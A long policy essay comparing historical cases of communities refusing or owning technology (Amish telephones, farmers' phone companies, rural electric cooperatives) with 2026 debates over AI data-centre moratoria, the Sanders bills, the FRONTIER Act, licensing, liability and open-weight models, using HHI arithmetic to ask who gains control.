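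Those who stayed still found a telephone useful at times, so families joined together to put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. A booth can't interrupt dinner, and a call costs the caller a walk. Businesses later moved their telephones closer to the workshop, but some Amish shops still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands by an outdoor phone. Lancaster's ban on telephones in the home has been part of the code since 1910, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*

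The Old Order Mennonites, a related group in the same county, made a different choice. Some of them owned shares in telephone companies, and Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, reports that one sat on the board of a company founded in 1902. In 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own such shares but didn't order them to give up their telephones. Two years later he agreed to a rule that barred the clergy from having telephones but let everyone else use them. The Mennonites had religious reasons for keeping out of worldly business, but they gave up their small say in how the companies were run while remaining customers.

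### Mobile phones and plain computers

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s because new housing developments had no landlines yet. Many churches might have treated mobile phones as ordinary business telephones if later models hadn't also come with cameras, text messages and, after 2007, fast internet access.

Nolt describes a 2014 talk to young people in Lancaster by an Amish businessman who had given up the mobile phone he once used for work. He argued that people can't make consistently good choices alone, and that a private device hides their choices from anyone who could help. That privacy threatens the way the Amish make decisions as well as the rules they arrive at. Neighbours can see who is using a phone booth at the end of a lane, but not what someone is reading on a mobile phone.

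One settlement that Ems studied responded with the "black-box phone". About 100 building crews left the settlement each day and needed to make calls. Someone connected a landline telephone to a box that used the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shared the phone, which was too bulky to carry around, and everyone nearby could hear the conversation. Ministers hoped the black-box phone would replace members' own mobile phones.

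In 2005, Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, introduced the Classic Word Processor, a computer that could handle documents, spreadsheets and invoices but had no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. A furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online used PcFreeMail, a service that let him exchange emails by fax.

Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as the community leaving members room to adapt and relying on conversation to keep them within bounds, not as members exploiting loopholes. *Tech-savvy Amish*, Anabaptist World's review of her book, gives a blunter account, in which ministers preach against these devices but do little to stop business owners from using them.

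Another explanation is that competition is weakening the rules. Ems (2021) writes in *Virtually Amish* that Amish people increasingly adopt computers, the internet and mobile devices to stay competitive in business. In 2007, a spokesman for some bishops was already worried that members weren't respecting the church's authority over mobile phones (Peaceful Societies, 2007). An Amish family can keep a television out of its home without losing any income, but a furniture maker whose customers will order only online would lose sales by refusing the internet.

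### What the Amish can't decide

In Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, Nolt found districts whose members had given up their mobile phones for a wireless box from a company such as Verizon or AT&T. The box carries calls to an old-fashioned cordless telephone and can't handle texts or video. Although the congregation chose to allow the box, the company sets the price of the service and decides how long to offer it. When American carriers switched off their 3G networks in 2022, anyone whose equipment relied on them had to replace it.

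The Amish, at roughly 0.1% of the American population, are also too few to influence the market by abstaining. If they all refused smartphones, the HHI for phone makers would hardly change, and no manufacturer would redesign a product to win them back. Hoover's word processor is a partial exception, because he decided what to leave out, but he still had to build it from parts that other companies designed.

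The Amish case therefore gives little support to either the warning that refusal concentrates control or the opposite view. It mainly shows that a determined group can follow its own rules for more than a century.

### Farmers who owned the telephone company

Other rural Americans wanted telephones and couldn't get them. The Bell company concentrated on cities, and its patents kept competitors out until the two most important patents expired in 1893 and 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then started within three years, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

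At the start of 1894 Bell operated 89% of the country's 266,000 telephones. By 1908 it operated 50% of 6.1 million (Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* (2010)). Bell's contribution to the national HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from about 7,900 points to 2,500, even though it had almost 13 times as many telephones as before. Its revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation, probably mainly because competition forced prices down. Control spread because a legal monopoly ended and new owners entered the market, which didn't require anyone to refuse a telephone.

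Many of the new owners were farmers. In the simplest arrangement, four to six neighbours connected their houses with a wire, sometimes the barbed wire already on their fences. Larger groups formed companies that sold shares and ran a switchboard, and small family firms often kept their switchboard in the kitchen. The cost was low because the farmers did much of the work. The State Historical Society of Iowa has a period account of a Wisconsin farmer who paid $19 for his telephone and was a director of a farmers' company with 60 miles of wire.

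By 1917 the United States had more than 53,000 telephone companies, about 51,000 of which took in less than $5,000 a year. These smaller companies averaged 35 telephones each and served 15% of all telephones, while Bell served 63%, according to Purple Motes' *the U.S. telephone industry has developed like agriculture* (2010). Many were the only company on their road, so the local HHI would have been 10,000, the maximum. But customers who owned their telephone company had little reason to fear its monopoly.

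The farmers controlled their own lines, charges and rules, but not calls to the rest of the country. *The Competitive Years* notes that Bell owned the long-distance lines. By 1910 more independent companies had connected to Bell than had stayed outside its system.

### Why the farmers' lines decayed

Farmers found it much easier to build a telephone line than to maintain one. *Rural Telephone Service* (1974), the federal Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own programme, describes companies that kept poor accounts, let members fall behind with their bills and made few repairs. The number of these companies peaked at about 60,000 in 1927. During the Depression, the smallest companies lost 37% of their telephones in five years, while Bell lost 0.5%.

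USDA census figures show how many farms had a telephone.

| Year | Farms with a telephone | Share of all farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2.50 million | 38.7% |
| 1930 | 2.14 million | 34.0% |
| 1940 | 1.53 million | 25.0% |
| 1950 | 2.06 million | 38.2% |
| 1959 | 2.41 million | 65.0% |

More than a third of the loss between 1920 and 1940 came before 1930, so the Depression can't fully explain it. According to Lewis's *Early Last-Mile Telephones* (2026), Bell also absorbed many small firms and lent money to others. Some owners sold their systems for very little or gave them to a larger company on condition that it keep the service going.

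In 1949 Congress let the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) lend for rural telephones at 2% interest for up to 35 years. The agency would lend only for automatic dialling, which many farmers' companies were too small to install, so they had to merge. In Iowa, 43 of them had combined into one cooperative by June 1950, and 24 more joined later. The loans kept ownership local but left it with far fewer organisations.

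The loans did less to spread telephones than the last column of the table suggests. The share of farms with telephones had already recovered by 1950, the year of the first loan. It then rose by 27 percentage points in nine years, but about two-thirds of that increase came from a fall in the number of farms. The loans probably did more for the quality of the service, since farmers who had made fewer than two calls a day on the old lines made as many as ten on the new ones.

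Local ownership of telephone service survived mainly where Bell had the least to gain. In 1981 Bell served 81% of American telephones and 1,483 other companies served the rest, according to NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency. Those companies covered 44% of the country's area, compared with Bell's 31%. *Rural Telephone Cooperatives*, from the University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives, counts 260 cooperatives, which serve 1.2 million people.

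### Electricity with federal loans

Only 10.9% of American farms had electricity from a power company in 1935. The companies said a rural line would cost as much as $2,000 a mile and doubted that farmers would use enough power to pay for it. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) that May, expecting it to lend mostly to those companies. The companies proposed rates that the REA's administrator, Morris Cooke, thought were far too high, and his first loans went to three cooperatives and a town.

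*Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik 2020) describes how the cooperatives worked. Each customer paid $5 to join and had one vote for the board, however much electricity they used. The REA lent the money at 2% to 3% and accepted the equipment as security, so members didn't risk their farms. REA engineers cut the average cost of a line to less than $825 a mile by the end of the 1930s.

The agency generally wanted about three members for each mile of line. At $825 a mile, their fees covered less than 2% of the cost:

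(3 × $5)/$825 ≈ 1.8%

Loans had to cover almost all the other costs. When farmers in Minnesota built an electric cooperative without federal help in 1914, each had to pay $400 to $750, according to MNopedia. Few farmers could afford that, and the country had only 33 electric cooperatives in 1930.

About half of American farms had electricity by the end of the Second World War, and more than 90% had it by 1953. Borrowers defaulted on less than 1% of the loans. Power companies would surely have reached many of these farms eventually, but the cooperatives gave them a reason to hurry, because a company that had ignored a district for years could now lose it permanently.

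For decades the cooperatives owned the wires but generated little of the electricity they supplied. In 1960 they still bought about 85% of it from commercial companies and public suppliers. This could have left them dependent on a few producers, but the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) could also lend them money to build a power station. The REA's *Rural Lines—USA* reports that merely suggesting such a loan sometimes lowered the commercial price. The agency had an interest in saying so, but Sablik also says the threat reduced costs.

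When small diesel generators proved expensive to run, groups of cooperatives joined to build large plants. By 1970 the cooperatives produced a little over 26% of their own power. The industry now has 832 local cooperatives and 63 that generate or buy power for them, and together they serve about 42 million people, according to NRECA's *Electric Co-op Fact Sheet*.

The cooperatives also depended on their lender. In December 1972 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) replaced their 2% loans with loans at 5%. The government received more than 3,000 letters of protest, and in May 1973 Congress set up a permanent fund for the programme. The standard rate stayed at 5%, though borrowers in the most sparsely populated areas could still get loans at 2%. Federal money remains important. USDA (2026) reported in May that it had invested $10.4 billion in rural electric systems since January 2025.

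The same kind of people organised the farmers' telephone companies and the electric cooperatives, so the cheap loans are a good explanation for why the cooperatives lasted so much better. But electricity was also worth more to a farm than a telephone. Sablik cites an estimate that farmers would have paid 24% of a year's income for electricity.

### Public AI models and downloaded ones

The Swiss AI model Apertus is one of the closest AI equivalents to an electric cooperative, although taxpayers paid for it instead of users. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the trained parameters, the code and the method for assembling the training data, and anyone may use the model commercially. They also excluded websites from the training data if the owners had told AI companies not to collect their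 pages, even if the owners objected after the pages had been copied. Commercial developers rarely assure owners who object that their work will be excluded in this way.

A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 5.8 million hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the total is roughly $12 million. Salaries, experiments and the supercomputer itself cost extra, but a small country can afford to train a model of this size.

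A small country can't easily afford to build one of the best language models. On tests of general knowledge, Switzerland's Apertus did about as well as a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, and the leading commercial models were already far ahead. Swisscom, the mostly state-owned telephone company, offered Apertus to business customers from the start. It is better suited to tasks such as translating or summarising documents than to the hardest programming.

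The Swiss also depend on foreign chips. They trained Apertus on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. In January 2025 the American government announced a rule that would have limited how many such chips Switzerland could buy. It withdrew the rule in May, before the limits took effect, but the Swiss had no vote on either decision.

An organisation that can't train a model can download an open-weight one. The 70-billion-parameter model Apertus takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 35 gigabytes in a compressed form that fits on one large AI chip. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, runs open-weight models on its own machines for researchers at German universities. The researchers' questions needn't leave the centre, and no supplier can switch off or alter the copy it runs. By contrast, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon certain uses of Claude partly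 because the Pentagon had no right to keep the model.

But a downloaded model soon becomes outdated, and its users have no say in whether a better one follows. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which could stop releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that his company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta had already denied companies based in the European Union the right to use some of its image-reading models. New laws could also restrict open releases.

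GWDG is in a better position than an Amish builder with a Verizon box, because nobody can cut off what it already has. But it has less influence than an electric cooperative had over its power supplier, because it can't credibly threaten to build a leading model itself. Universities could gain that influence by jointly paying for a leading model, as the cooperatives did with power stations, but they would need far more than $12 million.

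### Where ownership isn't enough

Even farmers who owned their telephone lines needed the government's help to make long-distance calls. Under threat of an antitrust case, Bell's parent company, AT&T, promised in 1913 to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without official approval. Congress weakened the second promise in 1921 by exempting approved telephone mergers from antitrust law, and AT&T resumed buying competitors.

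Law can also protect people who own only a telephone. AT&T long forbade customers to connect equipment it hadn't supplied. Federal regulators ended that rule in 1968 in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. The decision covered wired telephones, and mobile networks have their own rules, but it helped create a market where anyone can buy a plain telephone and attach it to something else. The Amish black-box phone comes from that market.

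A congregation can keep telephones out of its members' kitchens without anyone's permission, and no cooperative or regulator could do that for it. But it can't make a carrier keep an old network running or offer a phone without a camera. Customers who own the carrier can vote on these things if they can also raise the money to maintain it. For the parts they can't afford to own, such as long-distance lines in 1913 or advanced chips today, they need a government that is willing to set terms for the supplier and has the authority to do so, which the Swiss government doesn't have over Nvidia.

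## What construction bans, pauses and licensing would do to control of advanced AI

An American town can turn away a data centre because it decides how people may use its land. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states used that power. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of those votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) gives a higher total, with 46 of 47 measures passing. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

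Many voters had local reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. A Gallup poll cited by Giella found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area, but that figure doesn't measure opposition to data centres elsewhere. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), however, argues that data centres have become a proxy for broader worries about AI because they are its most visible part.

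Local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures in the same Brookings commentary. That was about as many as in all of 2025. The total includes delays as well as cancellations, and developers can often build a rejected project elsewhere, so the lost capacity is probably much smaller.

Local refusals may slightly favour large builders. When one town refuses, a company with 20 proposed sites loses 5% of its plans, while a start-up with a single site loses everything. A large company can also afford its own power plant or a long lawsuit. The town gains control over its land, and if it can credibly refuse, it can bargain over noise and electricity bills.

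States can refuse on a larger scale. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there, wants Texas to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost the state about $3.3 billion, though a US senator has no vote on state taxes. Ending the exemption would be milder than a moratorium because companies could still build. Each would lose a tax break in proportion to what it buys, so the change wouldn't burden small builders most, as a fixed fee would.

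### The two Sanders bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country, including projects already under way, but existing data centres could keep running. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced a companion bill in June in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

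The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Among other things, those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, give workers a share of the gains, and let affected communities reject a data centre. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The export ban is a serious attempt to keep production from moving abroad, though China makes some of its own chips.

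Sanders's second bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, covers AI systems themselves (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass.

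*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence very broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already on sale. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

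Some of the bill's critics want AI to slow down. One is Gary Marcus, who called for a boycott of generative AI six days after Sanders and Casar announced their plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but objects to a permanent, unilateral ban.

Scientists have also called for a halt without waiting for a law. In 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, later called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and a scientific consensus that it was safe. Such statements are not binding, and no leading company paused because of the 2023 letter. The heads of Google DeepMind and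 Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too.

| Refusal | Whom it would bind | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local measure | Builders in one town or county | Build elsewhere |
| Texas moratorium | Builders in Texas | Build in another state |
| Federal data-centre moratorium | Builders throughout the United States | Run existing data centres |
| Federal pause on advanced AI | Developers in the United States | Sell and improve less advanced systems |
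| Open letters | Nobody | Anything |

Neither Sanders bill is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Who would gain from a building freeze

Whether a freeze on new data centres concentrates control depends on who would have built them. Suppose three companies own 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power. Their HHI, the sum of their squared percentage shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A freeze would keep it there, so the freeze concentrates control only if the HHI would otherwise have fallen.

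| Situation | Units of computing power | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Building freeze | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
| Smaller firms and a newcomer would have built most | 70, 50, 60, 20 | 2,850 |
| The leader would have built most | 130, 50, 20 | 4,950 |

In the second row, total capacity doubles to 200 units, the leader's share falls to 35%, and a newcomer gets 10%. A freeze would have protected the leader from this competition. In the third row, the leader's share rises to 65%, so a freeze would have restrained the leader.

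To see which way new construction is pushing, take each builder's existing percentage share, s, and multiply it by the fraction of the new capacity it is building, t. Then add up the results:

x = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …

Let x be the average current percentage share of the firms that build, weighted by how much each builds. A small amount of building lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, if x is below the HHI divided by 100, which is 38 here. When smaller firms and a newcomer build most, x is 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 24, so building lowers concentration. When the leader builds most, x is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46, so building raises it.

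The evidence on real companies doesn't fit either pattern neatly. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres and their equipment. They already owned a large part of the world's AI computing power. On this evidence, a freeze would mainly restrain the leaders. The Senate bill cites Meta's site in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

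Newcomers have grown quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the next year it built one of the world's largest AI data centres, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in about four months. A national freeze on construction in 2023 would have prevented that. Specialist developers also build data centres. Skybox's campus in Hutto, Texas, for example, is due to have 600 megawatts of power. These developers often lease their buildings to large technology companies, so a building permit may not show who will control the computers.

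Nobody outside the industry has a complete list of who owns existing capacity and who will own what is under construction. Without one, we can't work out x reliably, and the evidence doesn't support confident claims that a freeze would help or hurt the leaders.

A freeze would also give more power to the cloud companies that rent out computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from larger companies, as do most start-ups and universities that need a lot of it. If demand kept rising while supply did not, rents would go up, and the owners could choose which customers to serve. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his economic reasoning is sound. The HHI would not reflect this change, because every owner would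 keep the same share.

The ban on upgrades in Sanders's bill would weaken the advantage of companies that already own data centres. AI chips improve so quickly that a data centre nobody can upgrade soon becomes expensive to run for the work it does. Without that ban, these companies could install better chips in their buildings, while newcomers would have nowhere to put any.

### When the maker is also the customer

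Consumers could make the Clipper chip worthless by not buying it, but an AI company can benefit greatly from a model it never sells. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

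Both figures are Anthropic's own. The first could easily mislead, because a company's engineers still choose what to build when its models write most of the code. But even the lower figure suggests that a leading company would keep using its models if the public refused them all.

The leading companies also depend on consumers to different degrees. Anthropic has said that businesses provide about 80% of its revenue, while OpenAI put its figure at around 40% in the spring of 2026. If consumers cut their spending on chatbots by a tenth and businesses spent the same as before, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its revenue and OpenAI about 6%. Neither loss would stop the company from training its next model. Governments are also customers, and some agencies, like the NSA with Mythos, reportedly get access to a model before the public does.

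Public objections can still affect an AI company through its business customers, because customers such as banks and hospitals have reputations to protect. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They drew on academic work, journalism, industry reports, cases from an AI incident database and a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons into six groups, only one of which covers resistance from employees, users or activists. The others include poor data, high costs and legal concerns. They found that reasons unrelated to ethics often drove the decision. So a campaign against a company's use of AI may be most likely to succeed when the system is already expensive or unreliable.

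Internal use matters even more for regulation. If a law requires approval only before a product's release, a company can use its best model internally while it waits, to write code or design the next model. The law then delays the benefits for the public but not for the company. One condition for ending Sanders's data-centre moratorium has this weakness, because it requires government review of AI products only before release. His second bill would pause development as well.

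Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation of the most advanced AI should focus on the companies that develop it and apply once a company spends a certain amount on AI research or computing. An inspector could then ask how the company makes decisions and how it uses its models internally, whether or not it sells them.

### Size thresholds

The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, partly follows this approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

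| Developer | Which companies it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on serious safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

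Training the Swiss model Apertus took about a sixteenth as many operations as the FRONTIER threshold, so the bill wouldn't affect it. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill deals with "only the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

Approval costs may have kept some small companies out of the seed business, but a fixed cost would probably matter much less in advanced AI. By the industry's own estimate, approval made up 26% of the cost of a new GM crop. Suppose a safety assessment costs a very large AI developer $50 million a year. A developer counts as very large only if it already spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the assessment would add about 1.5% to that spending. In the fixed-cost model used for GM crops, an increase of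 that size would reduce a four-firm market only to about 3.96 firms.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out a loophole. A company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would face only the basic reporting duties. King would apply the strictest rules to a company that passed either test.

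That loophole has some merit for competition, because it gives a well-funded newcomer time to catch up before it faces the same rules as OpenAI. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes the opposite complaint about a framework that Anthropic proposed, in which either revenue of over $500 million or research spending of over $1 billion a year would be enough. The paper argues that this could bring a laboratory under the rules before it had earned anything. A new company with no customers can still build a dangerous model, so King's version is safer, though it burdens newcomers more than the present one.

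King also objects that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If researchers found ways to train an equally powerful model with a tenth of the computing power, the strongest new models might fall outside the law.

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can raise or lower it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains such a model has the same main duties as Google. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. They are probably a heavier burden for a small developer, but they don't require approval before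 release.

### Licences for developers or for inspectors

The Sanders–Casar bill would in effect require a licence, since developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced AI. The main danger to competition is delay, because established companies could keep selling their approved models while officials examined a newcomer's. Meanwhile, the newcomer would be paying for chips that brought in no revenue. A six-month wait could easily cost more than the tests. The department could reduce the problem by setting deadlines and reviewing small developers' applications first.

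The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. A very large developer could release a model without permission, but a licensed organisation would continually assess its safety measures and report to the government every six months. King thinks the inspectors would compete on quality because the government could revoke their licences for biased or careless work.

However, each company would choose and pay its own inspector, and the bill would cover very few companies. An inspector with only one client might have to close if it lost that client, so it would be reluctant to annoy the company. The bill requires a yearly report on the inspectors' independence, which suggests that its sponsors are aware of the danger.

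The bill would also give one official, the Secretary of Commerce, the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power is stronger than one over consumer products alone, because it covers models that a company hasn't released.

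### The charge of capture

Critics of AI regulation often say that the leading companies want rules to keep out rivals. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that whether regulation favours the leading companies depends on what the rules are, according to Fortune (2026). He said that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size.

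Both men have a point. A revenue exemption does protect small companies, but most of them aren't trying to build the most advanced models. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* observes that a challenger starts to face the rules just as it becomes a credible threat. By then, though, the challenger would have billions of dollars and could afford to comply. The argument would be much stronger if the rules copied one company's internal procedures, since that company would already have paid for them.

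In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluations, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Under that draft, the government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The court would not defer to officials or evaluators, and it would have to consider how much the order would harm the developer.

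A law can benefit incumbents by being too strict for their rivals or too weak to restrain the incumbents themselves. The draft fits the second description better, since it would have done little to keep newcomers out but would have made Anthropic harder to control. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the draft might even have made it harder than it is now to get a court order against a model.

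The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in light of its dispute with the Pentagon, which gave the company a reason to fear officials with broad powers. Hashim also credits the draft with useful provisions on company security and on AI that does AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise it.

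State laws give the public a second way to control AI companies when Congress does nothing. California, New York and Illinois have passed or are considering safety rules for advanced AI. OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy these rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

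A single national rule is cheaper to follow, which helps small companies most. But it moves authority from 50 state governments to the federal government, so a company has to win over only Congress and one department. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the broader version in an earlier draft of the bill.

### Liability, open models and agreements between rivals

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes instead of requiring it to get permission first. It imposes no fixed fee on newcomers, but it restrains a small company less than a large one. A developer with $50 million in assets that causes $1 billion in damage can pay for at most 5% of it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance would solve part of it, but large companies could afford the premiums more easily.

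Fines can have the opposite bias, falling harder on small companies. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is about 7% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but more than seven times the annual revenue of a company with $50 million. A court needn't impose the maximum, but a small company's investors would still worry about it.

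Rules on open-weight models present a harder choice. A ban on releasing them would concentrate control over supply almost by definition, because users would have to rent every powerful model from its owner. The companies that keep their models closed would gain most. But once a developer has released a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. This protects a German university from its supplier, but it also means the public cannot undo the release if it changes its mind. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop further distribution but could do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

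The Trump administration had been considering limits on open-weight models because many of the best are Chinese. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits. Nvidia has an interest in the question because it sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI and Google signed after critics noticed their absence. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes the models good. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course, exempting open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

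Antitrust law is supposed to prevent companies from concentrating control, but it may also stop them from agreeing to slow down. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats. In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

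The model from the GM section shows why they might be suspicious. With four equal firms and a − c of 100, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400 before fixed costs. If they all agree to produce 12.5 units instead, the price rises and each earns 625. The HHI is 2,500 in both cases. Companies can therefore profit from restraint even if none of them cares about safety. An agreement to train less powerful models differs somewhat from an agreement to sell less, but it would save each company a lot of money on research. A narrow exemption for sharing information about attacks carries much less risk than one that lets rivals jointly set the pace of development.

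Antitrust enforcement against AI companies alone would also miss some of their power. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that Congress never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, including cloud computing, data brokers and app stores. A new company might train an excellent model and still have to rent computers from one large company and reach customers through another.

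### Could a pause concentrate power?

The objection that a pause would preserve the leaders' position depends on whether the law stops all progress or only sets a ceiling. Suppose a leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability, its closest rival scores 80, and each improves by 10 points a year. If the law stops both companies from improving their models, the gap stays at 20. If it forbids only models that score above 100, the rival catches up in two years. A ceiling should make the market more competitive. The Sanders–Casar pause sounds more like a ceiling because it covers only the most advanced systems.

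A ceiling works only if inspectors can find models that companies keep to themselves. The leaders could also keep buying chips during the pause and start training much larger models the day it ended. A freeze on data centres would prevent this, but it could leave the rival without the computers it needed to catch up. Sanders's two bills could therefore work against each other.

A stronger objection is that the government could gain too much control. The new department would decide which advanced models companies could deploy and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A president who controlled it could reward friendly companies and punish critics, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. If the armed forces were exempt from the ban, they could become the only legal owners of the most powerful AI, much as the shogunate kept its own guns. Some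 proposals go further, such as a 2025 Senate bill on congress.wiki that would have officials plan for "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

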